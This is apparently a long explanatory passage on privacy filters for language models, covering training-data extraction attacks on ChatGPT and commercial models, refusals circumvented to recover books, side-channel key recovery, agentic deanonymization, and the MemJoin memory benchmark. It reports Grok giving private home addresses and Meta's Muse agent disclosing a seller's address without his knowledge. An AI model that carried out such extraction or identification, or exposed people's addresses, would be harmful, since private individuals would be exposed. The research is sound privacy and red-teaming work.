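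Short details are a bigger problem for privacy. A phone number usually takes up fewer than ten tokens, so the filter can block it only when the model also repeats some of the words around it in the training data. If a user asks for Ana Ruiz's number and the model gives it in a newly worded sentence, the output contains no stored ten-token sequence. Storing shorter sequences would catch more numbers, but it would also block ordinary phrases.

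Even at a sequence length of ten tokens, MemFree blocks parts of some legitimate answers. The team checked the reference answers to standard tests against the filter and found at least one blocked sequence in 89 per cent of summaries of US bills, often part of a statute's name, and in 87 per cent of summaries of scientific papers. The Bloom filter's false positives probably account for much of this. A 200-token summary contains 191 ten-token sequences, so at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{191}$, or about 85 per cent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would take only 50 per cent more memory. MemFree also replaces only one token per alarm, which may not harm the answer.

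Russian answers fared much worse, with 43 per cent of their ten-token sequences in the filter. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English and splits Russian words into many small tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. Exact matching can work better in some languages than in others, even though it avoids the trouble detectors have with unfamiliar names.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, brought this kind of filter to many users. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that June, to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub did not publish exactly how the filter works.

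Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in Copilot's filter as in MemFree. Copilot withheld a well-known function in its original form but produced it with superficial changes, such as different variable names. Sometimes it did so without any encouragement, when small errors, capital letters or spacing made its output differ from the original. A filter that looks for matching text can therefore pass a copy that has the same content in a different form. The team also found that GPT-3 and PaLM, which had no such filter, often continued well-known texts even after a change of formatting, so Copilot was probably not a special case. The team sent their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting the paper.

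GitHub's current documentation describes a similar check. Copilot takes each suggestion with its surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, and compares it with an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Typically, fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions match. Users can block matches, or allow them and get a link to the original code and its licence. With blocking on, GitHub also hides near matches "in most GitHub Copilot products", but the documentation doesn't define a near match or give an error rate. It is therefore unclear whether the failures of 2022 persist.

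Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks in the background, is an exception. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent still writes matching code when a company has chosen to block it, and highlights the match in a log.

The index also differs from the model's training data. GitHub refreshes it every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Suppose a programmer publishes a password by mistake and deletes the repository a week later. A model trained on a copy made during that week may have learned the password, but an index built afterwards won't contain it. GitHub designed the feature to help programmers deal with licences, and a link to the source is useful for that, but if the matching text contained personal data, the link would lead the reader to more of it.

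### Extraction from ChatGPT

Providers also train chat models to avoid repeating their training data, and in 2023 this seemed to work. When Nasr and colleagues tried their usual method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02 per cent of the output was copied from training data. They then found a kind of request that made the model continue text as an untuned model would, which raised the copying rate about 150-fold. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, and they estimated that a bigger budget could yield about a gigabyte.

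The researchers searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal data, using patterns to find phone numbers and addresses and a language model to find less regular items. Of these outputs, 16.9 per cent contained personal details that also appeared in the researchers' copy of the web, so the model had not made them up. The details belonged to dozens of people. Because all the outputs came from the attack, the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT exposed such details in ordinary conversation.

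The study also shows how hard it is for an outsider to build a complete filter. OpenAI's training data were secret, so the team matched the outputs against nine terabytes of public web text. In a sample of 494 outputs, the team found 70 copies this way and 150 by searching Google manually. A filter based on the nine terabytes would have missed more than half of the copies in the sample. The provider is much better placed to build one because it has the original data.

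Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack at the end of August 2023 and published it 90 days later. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* then reported that ChatGPT flagged requests to repeat a word forever as breaches of its rules. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's own summary, had warned that such a measure stops one exploit but leaves the vulnerability, because the memorized text is still in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, describes two attacks that recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

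When the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already disclosed, it completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly. An ordinary test of this kind would therefore have missed how much training data the model could disclose. A closely related model without the chat training completed 75 per cent. To find out what its filter has to stop, a provider should also test the model as it was before chat training.

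### Whole books from newer models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models with their safeguards on. They asked each model to continue a book from its opening words and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to circumvent a refusal? |
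|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table isn't a ranking. The book it covers was also unusually easy to extract. The team tried eleven books in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. A famous novel presumably appears in the training data many times, whole or in quotations, while a private person's address may appear only once or twice. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often models leak personal data.

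The result suggests that these systems had no effective check for copied text, at least for these books. Even a filter that only crudely compared replies with the training data should have stopped the output long before the last chapter. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The team notified the four providers in September 2025, and three acknowledged the report. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

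Blocking the output may not be enough for copyright law either, because a filter leaves memorized text inside the model. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that such text can itself be an infringing copy.

### When a refusal reveals the text

A filter that blocks copies of training data can also leak the text it is meant to protect, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. If the system never prints a sequence from the training data, then any sequence it does print was not in that data. If the system fails to print something that the model would almost certainly have written, the filter has probably blocked it, and the text is probably in the training data.

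This is the side channel that exposed the names on ChatGPT's block list, but here the list is the training data. Just confirming that a text is in the training data can be harmful. Suppose a clinic trains a model on its letters to patients and adds a filter so that the model can't quote them. Someone who suspects that Ana Ruiz has diabetes could use the filter's behaviour to check whether the letters contain a sentence saying so, even if the model never learned it.

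Debenedetti and colleagues first tried this on Copilot, to find out when GitHub had collected its training data. They took changes that programmers had made to a popular open-source project over several years and checked which ones Copilot could reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce all the changes made after October 2021, while the filter seemed to block most of the older ones. They concluded that GitHub had collected the data around that month, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. The date is harmless and the code was public, but the experiment worked on a commercial product whose filter was secret and used approximate matching.

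They then simulated a more serious case with GPT-Neo. They built a Bloom filter from every 20-token sequence in the model's training data and added 1,000 private keys of the kind that give access to servers. The model had never trained on these keys, so it could not have memorized them.

| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
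| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The success rate was nearly the same for all three models, as one would expect if the information came from the filter. Nobody could guess a whole key at once, but the filter's reactions confirmed or ruled out one small piece at a time. Similarly, a four-digit combination lock has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, opening it takes at most 40 attempts.

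The experiment assumed that the attacker already knew how the text began, which is realistic for keys, since their files start with a standard header. A letter with an unknown opening would be harder to recover. The simulated filter also stored every sequence, including those that occurred only once, whereas Ippolito and colleagues stored only frequently repeated ones. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to one filter design and doesn't measure how many keys someone could extract from Copilot.

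### Why private training doesn't cover the filter

Differential privacy is the strongest general protection for training data. It limits how much any single training example can affect the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M(D)$ be the system that results from $D$. The system is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D) \in O] + \delta$$

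and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A small $\varepsilon$ and a very small $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly tell whether the example was there. Training methods achieve this by limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise. Ippolito and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that it makes models worse, and that no leading language model used it when they wrote.

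The guarantee covers the trained model and anything computed from it, as long as nothing consults the original data again. A filter built from the original data does exactly that. Suppose $D$ contains a letter $x$ and $D'$ doesn't. With $D$, the filter blocks $x$, so the system prints it with probability 0. With $D'$, the system prints it with some probability $q$ when a user asks for it. The definition then requires

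$$q \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta = \delta$$

In practice $\delta$ is often about one in 100,000, while $q$ can be close to 1 if the user has made the text easy to repeat. The inequality then fails however large $\varepsilon$ is, and adding more noise during training can't help, because the difference comes from the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the filter as having unbounded sensitivity to a single example.

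Deduplication can cause a similar failure because it also uses the raw data outside the private training step. In an experiment on images, the training method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of at most 3, but an attack on the whole system showed that the true value was at least 22. A provider that advertises differential privacy should therefore say whether the claim covers the filters as well as the model.

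### Ways to close the side channel

Debenedetti and colleagues did not test any countermeasure for this filter, so the case for each one rests mostly on reasoning.

Rate limits would slow key recovery. At 1,000 queries a day, 340,000 queries take 340 days, but someone with 100 accounts would need less than four. A limit would also do little to stop a person from checking one sentence about Ana Ruiz, which takes far fewer queries. The filter could also block some harmless text at random, so that a refusal would be weaker evidence that the text is in the filter. Bloom filters already do this by accident, through their false positives. However, any text that the system prints would still be certain not to be in the filter.

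Storing only repeated text looks more promising. A key or a letter that occurs once would never enter the filter, so the filter's behaviour could not reveal it. Ippolito and colleagues tested this design as a defence against copying, and it let through four passages out of more than 12,000. Neither study tested it against the side channel. The design also leaves rare text unprotected if the model memorizes it. Such memorization was uncommon with GPT-Neo, but the models now in use are much larger, and larger models memorize more.

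A provider could also leave secrets out of the index, but it would first have to find them, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter often missed secrets even in simple sentences. Private keys are easier to find because a simple pattern can match their standard header. The provider could remove them from the training data and the index, and use a separate rule to block anything in a reply that looks like a private key. That rule would block both real and made-up keys, so a refusal would reveal nothing about the training data. None of these studies tested this combination. This approach wouldn't work for a patient's letter, which has no fixed format, so the clinic would do better to keep such letters out of the training data.

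## Identification without names or numbers

A manager at the online shop asks its assistant to summarise last month's returns. The reply includes the line, "A hospital pharmacist from Eastgate, born in 1971, sent back a blood-glucose meter." The line contains no name, phone number or account number, and it doesn't copy any training text. But a colleague may well recognise the pharmacist, and would then learn something about their health.

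### How ordinary details add up

Say the city has a million inhabitants. One in 2,000 is a hospital pharmacist, one in 20 lives in Eastgate, and one in 60 was born in 1971. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 0.4$$

An expected number below one means that most combinations this specific fit nobody. But the reply describes a real customer, so at least one person fits. With about 0.42 others expected, the chance that the customer is the only person in the city who fits is roughly $e^{-0.42}$, or 66 per cent.

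Real traits are rarely independent. The correct calculation takes each trait among the people who already have the earlier ones:

$$N \times P(\text{job}) \times P(\text{district} \mid \text{job}) \times P(\text{year} \mid \text{job, district})$$

If the main hospital is in Eastgate, perhaps one in five of the city's 500 hospital pharmacists lives there, and the expected number rises to 1.7. If Eastgate is an hour's drive from any hospital and only one pharmacist in 100 lives there, it falls to 0.08. Dependence between traits can therefore make people with typical combinations harder to identify and people with unusual combinations easier to identify. Working pharmacists were also born within a span of about 40 years, not 60, which raises the expected number slightly.

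A span detector fails here because no single span identifies the person. The job alone fits 500 people, the district 50,000 and the birth year almost 17,000, so there is no good reason to mark any of these details on its own. OpenAI's Privacy Filter might mask the birth year, which would leave 25 pharmacists in Eastgate. A better filter would need to estimate how many people fit the whole description, and few developers have population figures for every job and district. The details can also be spread across separate replies or sessions that an assistant has stored, so that no single reply contains the full combination.

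Researchers have known about this arithmetic for decades. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87 per cent of the US population. Sweeney worked with database columns, but language models can do something similar with ordinary prose.

### What a model can infer from text

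People reveal quasi-identifiers without stating them. Someone who complains that the tram made them late for the dispensary, and mentions starting school the year euro coins arrived, has revealed a rough location, a likely job and a birth year of about 1996. Researchers call guessing such traits attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization*, by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), was the first comprehensive study of how well language models do it. They concluded that models could infer personal data on a scale not possible before, and that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave well was an effective defence.

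Staab and colleagues also warned of chatbots that draw out personal details with seemingly harmless questions. A friendly question about someone's commute contains no identifying information, so an output filter would not flag it.

Later systems automate the whole process. Lermen and colleagues mention AutoProfiler, in which four cooperating agents extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. They add that models mostly use the same clues as a skilled human investigator but cost much less.

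### From a description to a name

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to describe published research, and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model found the right publication for six of them. A few of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee outright. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

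Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description. Anthropic may have answered the question of consent, but in doing so it conceded that the redaction did not make anyone anonymous.

The true identities behind interviews like these aren't public, so an outsider can't be certain that a match is right. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with people whose identities were known. They took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

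The larger tests used a four-step procedure instead of the agent. A model first summarises each account's posts as a profile. Software then converts the profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and picks the nearest candidates. A stronger model compares these candidates and chooses one or none. Finally, the system ranks its choices by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

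Wen and Li (2026) built their answer key differently in *AgentDoxx*, starting with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They had a model write an invented interview based on each person's real background, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. They asked 15 configurations of commercial and open models to identify the interviewees. Those with web search could run up to ten searches each, with results from the original forum removed.

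| Study | Anonymous text | Where the system looked | Correctly identified | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Scientists' interviews | Open web | 6 of 24 | 1 other confident match, rejected on checking |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | Open web | 9 of 33 | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News profiles | Open web | 226 of 338 | 25 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News accounts, matched to 987 LinkedIn profiles | 89,000 accounts | 45.1% | 1% of matches |
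| Lermen and colleagues | Reddit users' comments on films | 9,781 users | 2.8% | 1% of matches |
| Lermen and colleagues | Reddit histories, split by date | 10,000 profiles | About a third | 1% of matches |
| Wen and Li | Invented interviews based on real people | Open web | 47–48% (best five configurations) | 3–11% of confident matches (best six) |

The language models found 45.1 per cent of the LinkedIn users, a large improvement on the 0.1 per cent that Lermen and colleagues found with an older statistical method. The high rates don't apply to the average person, because people who link their accounts to their LinkedIn page, or invite strangers on Reddit to ask them anything, leave far more information to find than most. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of the real interviews and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They may have missed others, but for ordinary interviews this is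 a better guide than 48 per cent.

People in redacted legal documents have been harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify the people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. The amount of text also matters. At 90 per cent precision, the system identified 3.1 per cent of Reddit users who mentioned just one film in both halves of the test, and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more films in common.

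Switching off web search only partly prevents identification. In Wen and Li's tests, three open models named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees using only what they had learned in training. With search, the main difficulty was finding the right page. When the person appeared anywhere in the results, the models identified them in 91.2 per cent of cases.

### When the name is wrong

A wrong match exposes someone who didn't write the text. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model found the right person in its search results but didn't choose them, it named someone else 81.6 per cent of the time. If an interview includes criticism of an employer, the person wrongly named may have to explain it.

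The share of wrong matches depends heavily on how many of the anonymous people are in the searched collection at all. Call that share $\pi$. Lermen and colleagues calculate precision from three rates: the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly ($\mathrm{TPR}$), the share of findable people whom it mistakes for someone else ($\mathrm{FMR}$), and the share of people with no match for whom it names somebody anyway ($\mathrm{FPIR}$):

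$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{FMR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPIR}}$$

If a system identifies half of the findable people and both its error rates are 1 per cent, 98 per cent of its matches are right when everyone is findable. That share drops to 33 per cent when only one person in 100 is findable. Most of the results in the table come from tests in which everyone had a match.

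Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9 per cent of those people at 90 per cent precision. Their test provides only weak evidence for this estimate. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90 per cent precision would allow only one false match among the other 999,900. The test included just 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no false matches among them, its true false-match rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would mean about 600 wrong names for every nine right ones.

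### Photographs

A photograph contains quasi-identifiers too. The view from a kitchen window may include a church tower, a tram line and a bakery sign. Thousands of streets have one of these, but perhaps only one street has all three. A model that accepts images can combine these details just as it combines a job and a birth year.

Developers commonly restrict assistants from naming private people by their faces. An assistant under this rule could still identify someone from a name badge, a school uniform or the location. The reply "This looks like the north end of Eastgate, above the bakery" mentions no person or house number, but a stalker could use it to find the place. An output filter that checks only the reply can't determine whose window is above the bakery. Blocking every place name would prevent the assistant from telling a tourist which cathedral is in a holiday picture.

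### Removing more detail

The obvious remedy is to remove more than names and numbers. Wen and Li tested several ways of doing this on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had already solved. They edited the transcripts before the attacking models read them, but a developer could edit a reply in the same way before a person reads it. The table shows the success rate, averaged across 12 model configurations.

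| Change to the text | Characters changed | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and other listed items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks, then a model paraphrases | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
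| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking with Presidio, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. The revealing details, such as a role, a project and a period of years, contained few names to mask. Paraphrasing also left these biographical details in place.

Deleting passages chosen by a small model worked better. Wen and Li trained this model using records of what the attacking models had searched for and found. The approach is sensible because it selects details by how they expose people rather than by category, such as "address". But an average across attacking models overstates the protection, since a determined person will use the best model available. Kimi K3, an open model, still identified 54.5 per cent of the interviewees after the deletions.

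False details did about as well on average and kept every model from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the text, treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and named the right person anyway. The method also relied on a list of true facts about each interviewee, which an output filter wouldn't normally have.

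The share of characters changed is a poor measure of how much these edits damage a text. Changing the pharmacist's birth year from 1971 to 1984 alters two characters and makes the sentence false. Wen and Li acknowledge this and recommend measuring whether the text still serves its purpose, but they report only how much of it changed. Their table therefore shows how well each defence protects against identification, but not how much less useful it makes the text.

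Making details vaguer avoids false statements. The shop's assistant could write that "a health worker in their fifties from the east of the city" returned the meter. If one resident in 20 is a health worker, one in four lives in the east and one in six is in their fifties, about 2,100 people fit. A manager who wants to know which products are returned loses nothing with this vaguer sentence, and wouldn't need the customer mentioned at all. But the sentence is useless to a researcher studying how hospital pharmacists manage diabetes. Because the loss depends on the reader's purpose, no single measure of usefulness can determine how much detail a filter should remove.

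Some anonymisers search for the right level of detail by trial and error. One model tries to guess who or what the text describes, another rewrites the passages that revealed the answer, and they repeat this until the guesses fail. According to Wen and Li, earlier tests of these tools used attacking models without web search, which makes the tools look safer than they are. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) adds search to the process. A model with web access tries to identify the speaker and explains why the person fits, which helps another model list the identifying details. This seems the right test for an output filter too, but several rounds of searching would be far too slow for a chat reply.

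### Telling the model not to identify people

In another test, Wen and Li left the interviews unedited and told the models not to identify anyone. This lowered the average success rate to 21.6 per cent, a larger drop than any of the edits produced, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its high-effort setting named nobody correctly. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of the interviewees, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more than it had without the instruction.

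Even a reply without a name could identify the person. When the models withheld the name, 58 per cent of their answers still described the interviewee in detail. One answer replaced the name with a privacy notice but then mentioned a research fellow in biochemical engineering, two named institutions and an unusual kind of lectureship. A reader could use those details to search for the person online. A filter that looked only for names would have passed the reply, and a test that counted only names would have scored it as a success.

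In 37 per cent of the cases where the models withheld the name, they had already retrieved it during their searches, so it was in the search record even though the reply left it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a perfect score, had found the person in 62 per cent of the interviews.

### Chatbots that give out home addresses

Looking up a named person is easier than identifying an anonymous one, and some assistants will look people up on request. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* on giving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 private people, sometimes adding only the word "address". Ten replies contained the person's current home address, seven contained an old one, and four contained a work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok gave details of other people, often several with similar names. It refused outright once.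 Many replies also included unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI did not respond to questions. Grok's model card, which describes its safeguards, mentions filters that reject harmful requests, but Harrison Dupré found that it did not list requests for personal information among the harmful ones. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, treats the disclosures as harm that had already happened.

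A smaller test the following spring had different results. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave an old number and, when asked, an old home address, apparently from a PDF of a 2016 public-records request. Asked for another number, it gave one that belonged to a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give the number. One journalist's number is too little evidence to conclude that xAI had fixed Grok, but the two tests show that how a company's chatbot handles one request does not reliably predict how it will handle the next.

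A span detector could have masked most of these addresses and phone numbers, but it can't easily tell a private person's details from those of a business, as with the number of Fernando, the Spanish engineer.

An assistant can also refuse to give personal information and then explain where to look for it. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US privacy organisation EPIC, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search sites, which sell profiles compiled from public records. ChatGPT described such sites in general terms and named ten after a further question. These replies contained no personal data, so a privacy filter would have had nothing to detect.

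### Whether public information can leak

Much of this information was already public. Grok seems to have taken at least some of the addresses from people-search sites, which anyone can use. Novak points out that American cities once delivered phone books listing residents' numbers and addresses to every home, and nobody thought it strange. On this view, a chatbot that repeats a public address reveals nothing, and a filter that hides it only inconveniences people with honest reasons to ask.

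Sherman replies that a record is harder to get from a filing cabinet than online. To get a paper record, someone has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government office and complete a request. Online, a name and an approximate age may be enough. Abusers have used people-search sites for decades to find their victims, and an assistant that searches those sites and checks the results against social media makes this even easier. Lermen and colleagues use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people had when finding them was possible but took too much work.

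The counter-argument is stronger, mainly because of cost. An investigator who needs several hours per person will look for only a few people, and only with good reason. At $4 each, someone could try to identify every member of a support forum with 1,000 accounts for $4,000. The phone book is not a real precedent for that, because it listed people by name and could not be used to trace an anonymous post about an illness to its author. The claim that the information was public also does not apply to people whom a system names by mistake.

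An output filter can restore only part of the lost obscurity. It may stop an angry customer who asks an ordinary chatbot where someone lives, but it won't stop a person who runs an open model without a filter. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests were open models. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect such misuse even on their own systems, because summarising posts, finding similar profiles and ranking candidates each look like ordinary work.

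Sometimes an assistant has a good reason to disclose a private address. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Meta's Muse agent gave a seller's home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer and arranged a pickup without telling the seller. The buyer needed the address to collect the item. Muse's error was acting without the seller's knowledge, which a filter can't detect from the address.

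## Filters that judge whether a disclosure is appropriate

Ana Ruiz has epilepsy, and her AI assistant can read her medical letters. She asks it to write to a new doctor about her health, and then to tell her manager that she will be away on Thursday. Both drafts include the words "Ana has epilepsy". The doctor needs to know this, but the manager doesn't, and Ana has never mentioned it at work.

A detector of personal data can't distinguish the two messages, because the words are the same in both. Masking the diagnosis makes the first message useless, and leaving it in exposes Ana in the second. To handle both correctly, a filter has to account for who will read the message and why.

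### Five parameters of a disclosure

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats a disclosure as proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Under this theory, Ana's neurologist can tell her pharmacist about her epilepsy without any loss of privacy. The theory describes each disclosure by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as a promise not to pass it on. The table gives these parameters for Ana's two messages and for a third that she might send later.

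| Parameter | Message to the doctor | Notice of absence | Request to stop night shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant |
| Recipient | Doctor | Manager | Manager |
| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Ana agreed to share only the date | Ana agreed to share the reason |
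| Proper? | Yes | No | Yes |

The two messages to the manager differ only in their terms, so a rule that looked just at the recipient and the type of information would get one of them wrong. If $s$, $r$, $u$, $i$ and $c$ stand for the five parameters in order, and $N$ is the set of combinations that the norms allow, the full rule is

$$\text{permit} \iff (s, r, u, i, c) \in N$$

Nobody has a complete list of $N$, and researchers usually simplify the rule to make it testable. In *NeuroFilter*, for instance, permission depends only on the type of information and the recipient's role.

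### A second model as judge

$N$ is too large to write out, so developers can describe the relevant part in words and have a second model apply that description. This model, often called a critic or a judge, receives the draft, information about the recipient and a statement of what that recipient may learn. It compares each personal detail in the draft with the statement, then passes the draft, cuts the details that the statement doesn't allow or blocks the whole reply.

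Suppose the assistant has written to the manager, "Ana will be away on Thursday, as she has epilepsy and is seeing a neurologist." The assistant may disclose the date of the absence but nothing medical. A critic that can only delete text would remove everything after "Thursday" and leave a good message. It couldn't substitute "for a medical appointment", even if Ana would have been happy with that. But it also couldn't invent anything, which is an advantage over the generative redactors that added people to the text.

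*Contextual Candour* replaced a smaller filter model with GPT-5.1 and found that the choice of model matters a lot. Even a good filter model can be misled by what it reads.

### Sensitive facts that no single record contains

Long-term memory makes the judgement harder. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the booking code, and a third session includes a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant may write that the list is for a counselling session at that clinic on that date. The user never stated this in any one session, and a packing list doesn't require it.

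The paper's benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 synthetic cases of this kind. Each hides a relation between a person, a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. Three models checked every case before the researchers accepted it. None of them could connect the person to the service from a single session, at least two could recover the whole relation from the full history, and none could recover it after the researchers broke one of the links. In half the scenarios, the recipient is legitimate but would learn too much, and in the rest, the recipient or the purpose doesn't fit the information.

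The MemJoin team tested six memory systems, which store and summarise past sessions and retrieve up to five items for each new task. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. The team ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the complete relation. The last two columns count individual answers, 864 for each system.

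| Memory system | Cases disclosed without a filter | Complete disclosures without a filter | Complete disclosures with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 124 | 1 |
| LangMem | 5.9% | 72 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 82 | 1 |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 93 | 3 |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 92 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 83 | 0 |
| None (full history supplied) | 22.9% | 198 | 0 |

LangMem's low rate may reflect missing information rather than a decision to withhold it. Only 60 per cent of the material it supplied contained the service, place and date, so the model often had nothing to disclose. The problem also extended beyond one small model. With seven models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, every memory system produced some disclosures, in 0.7 to 20.1 per cent of cases.

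One experiment shows why a detector would struggle here. The researchers replaced the names and reference codes that linked one record to another, but left the service, place and date readable. Across 207 cases in which all three details remained visible, A-Mem's disclosure rate fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent and MemGPT's from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between records, which a check for sensitive values would miss because it would find the same values before and after the replacement.

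### What the MemJoin filter removed, and at what cost

The output filter was a critic running on GPT-5.6 Terra. For each case it received the task, the recipient, the purpose, the permitted scope, and the names of the kinds of detail that were necessary, prohibited or disputed, but not the hidden relation. It could keep an answer, delete exact spans, or substitute a fixed refusal if deletion would leave nothing useful. Complete disclosures across the six memory systems fell from 546 to 5.

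The team compared the filter with four changes to what the model reads. The results for A-Mem are typical of the trade-offs.

| Measure | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed | Answers that refused all or part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal values masked in the records | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Links between records removed | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
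| One record retrieved instead of up to five | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Output filter | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

The filter's apparent improvement to the assistant's work comes from how the benchmark defines success. In 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counts as complete only if it leaves out unrelated personal details. By deleting those details, the filter raised completion on these tasks from 21.4 to 54.8 per cent, averaged over the six systems. On the other 204 tasks, which only require certain content, completion fell from 13.6 to 12.0 per cent, which could be chance, while refusals rose from 10.4 to 13.3 per cent.

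Even that small loss of usefulness may be an underestimate, because few of the answers were useful to begin with. The model completed 12.8 per cent of all tasks with no history and at most 20.1 per cent with memory. With so few good answers in the test, it would be hard to tell if a filter damaged them.

The 99 per cent figure also needs qualification. It covers only complete disclosures, so an answer that links someone to a counselling programme at a named clinic but omits the date doesn't count. The critic received 24 answers to the same task together, and although it was told to consider each alone, a filter on a live service would have only one. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three models that graded the edited answers, though it could not decide a grade alone. Most importantly, only the filter received the statement of permitted scope. A fairer comparison would also give that statement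 to the model writing the answers, which might then have leaked less.

### Restricting what the main model sees

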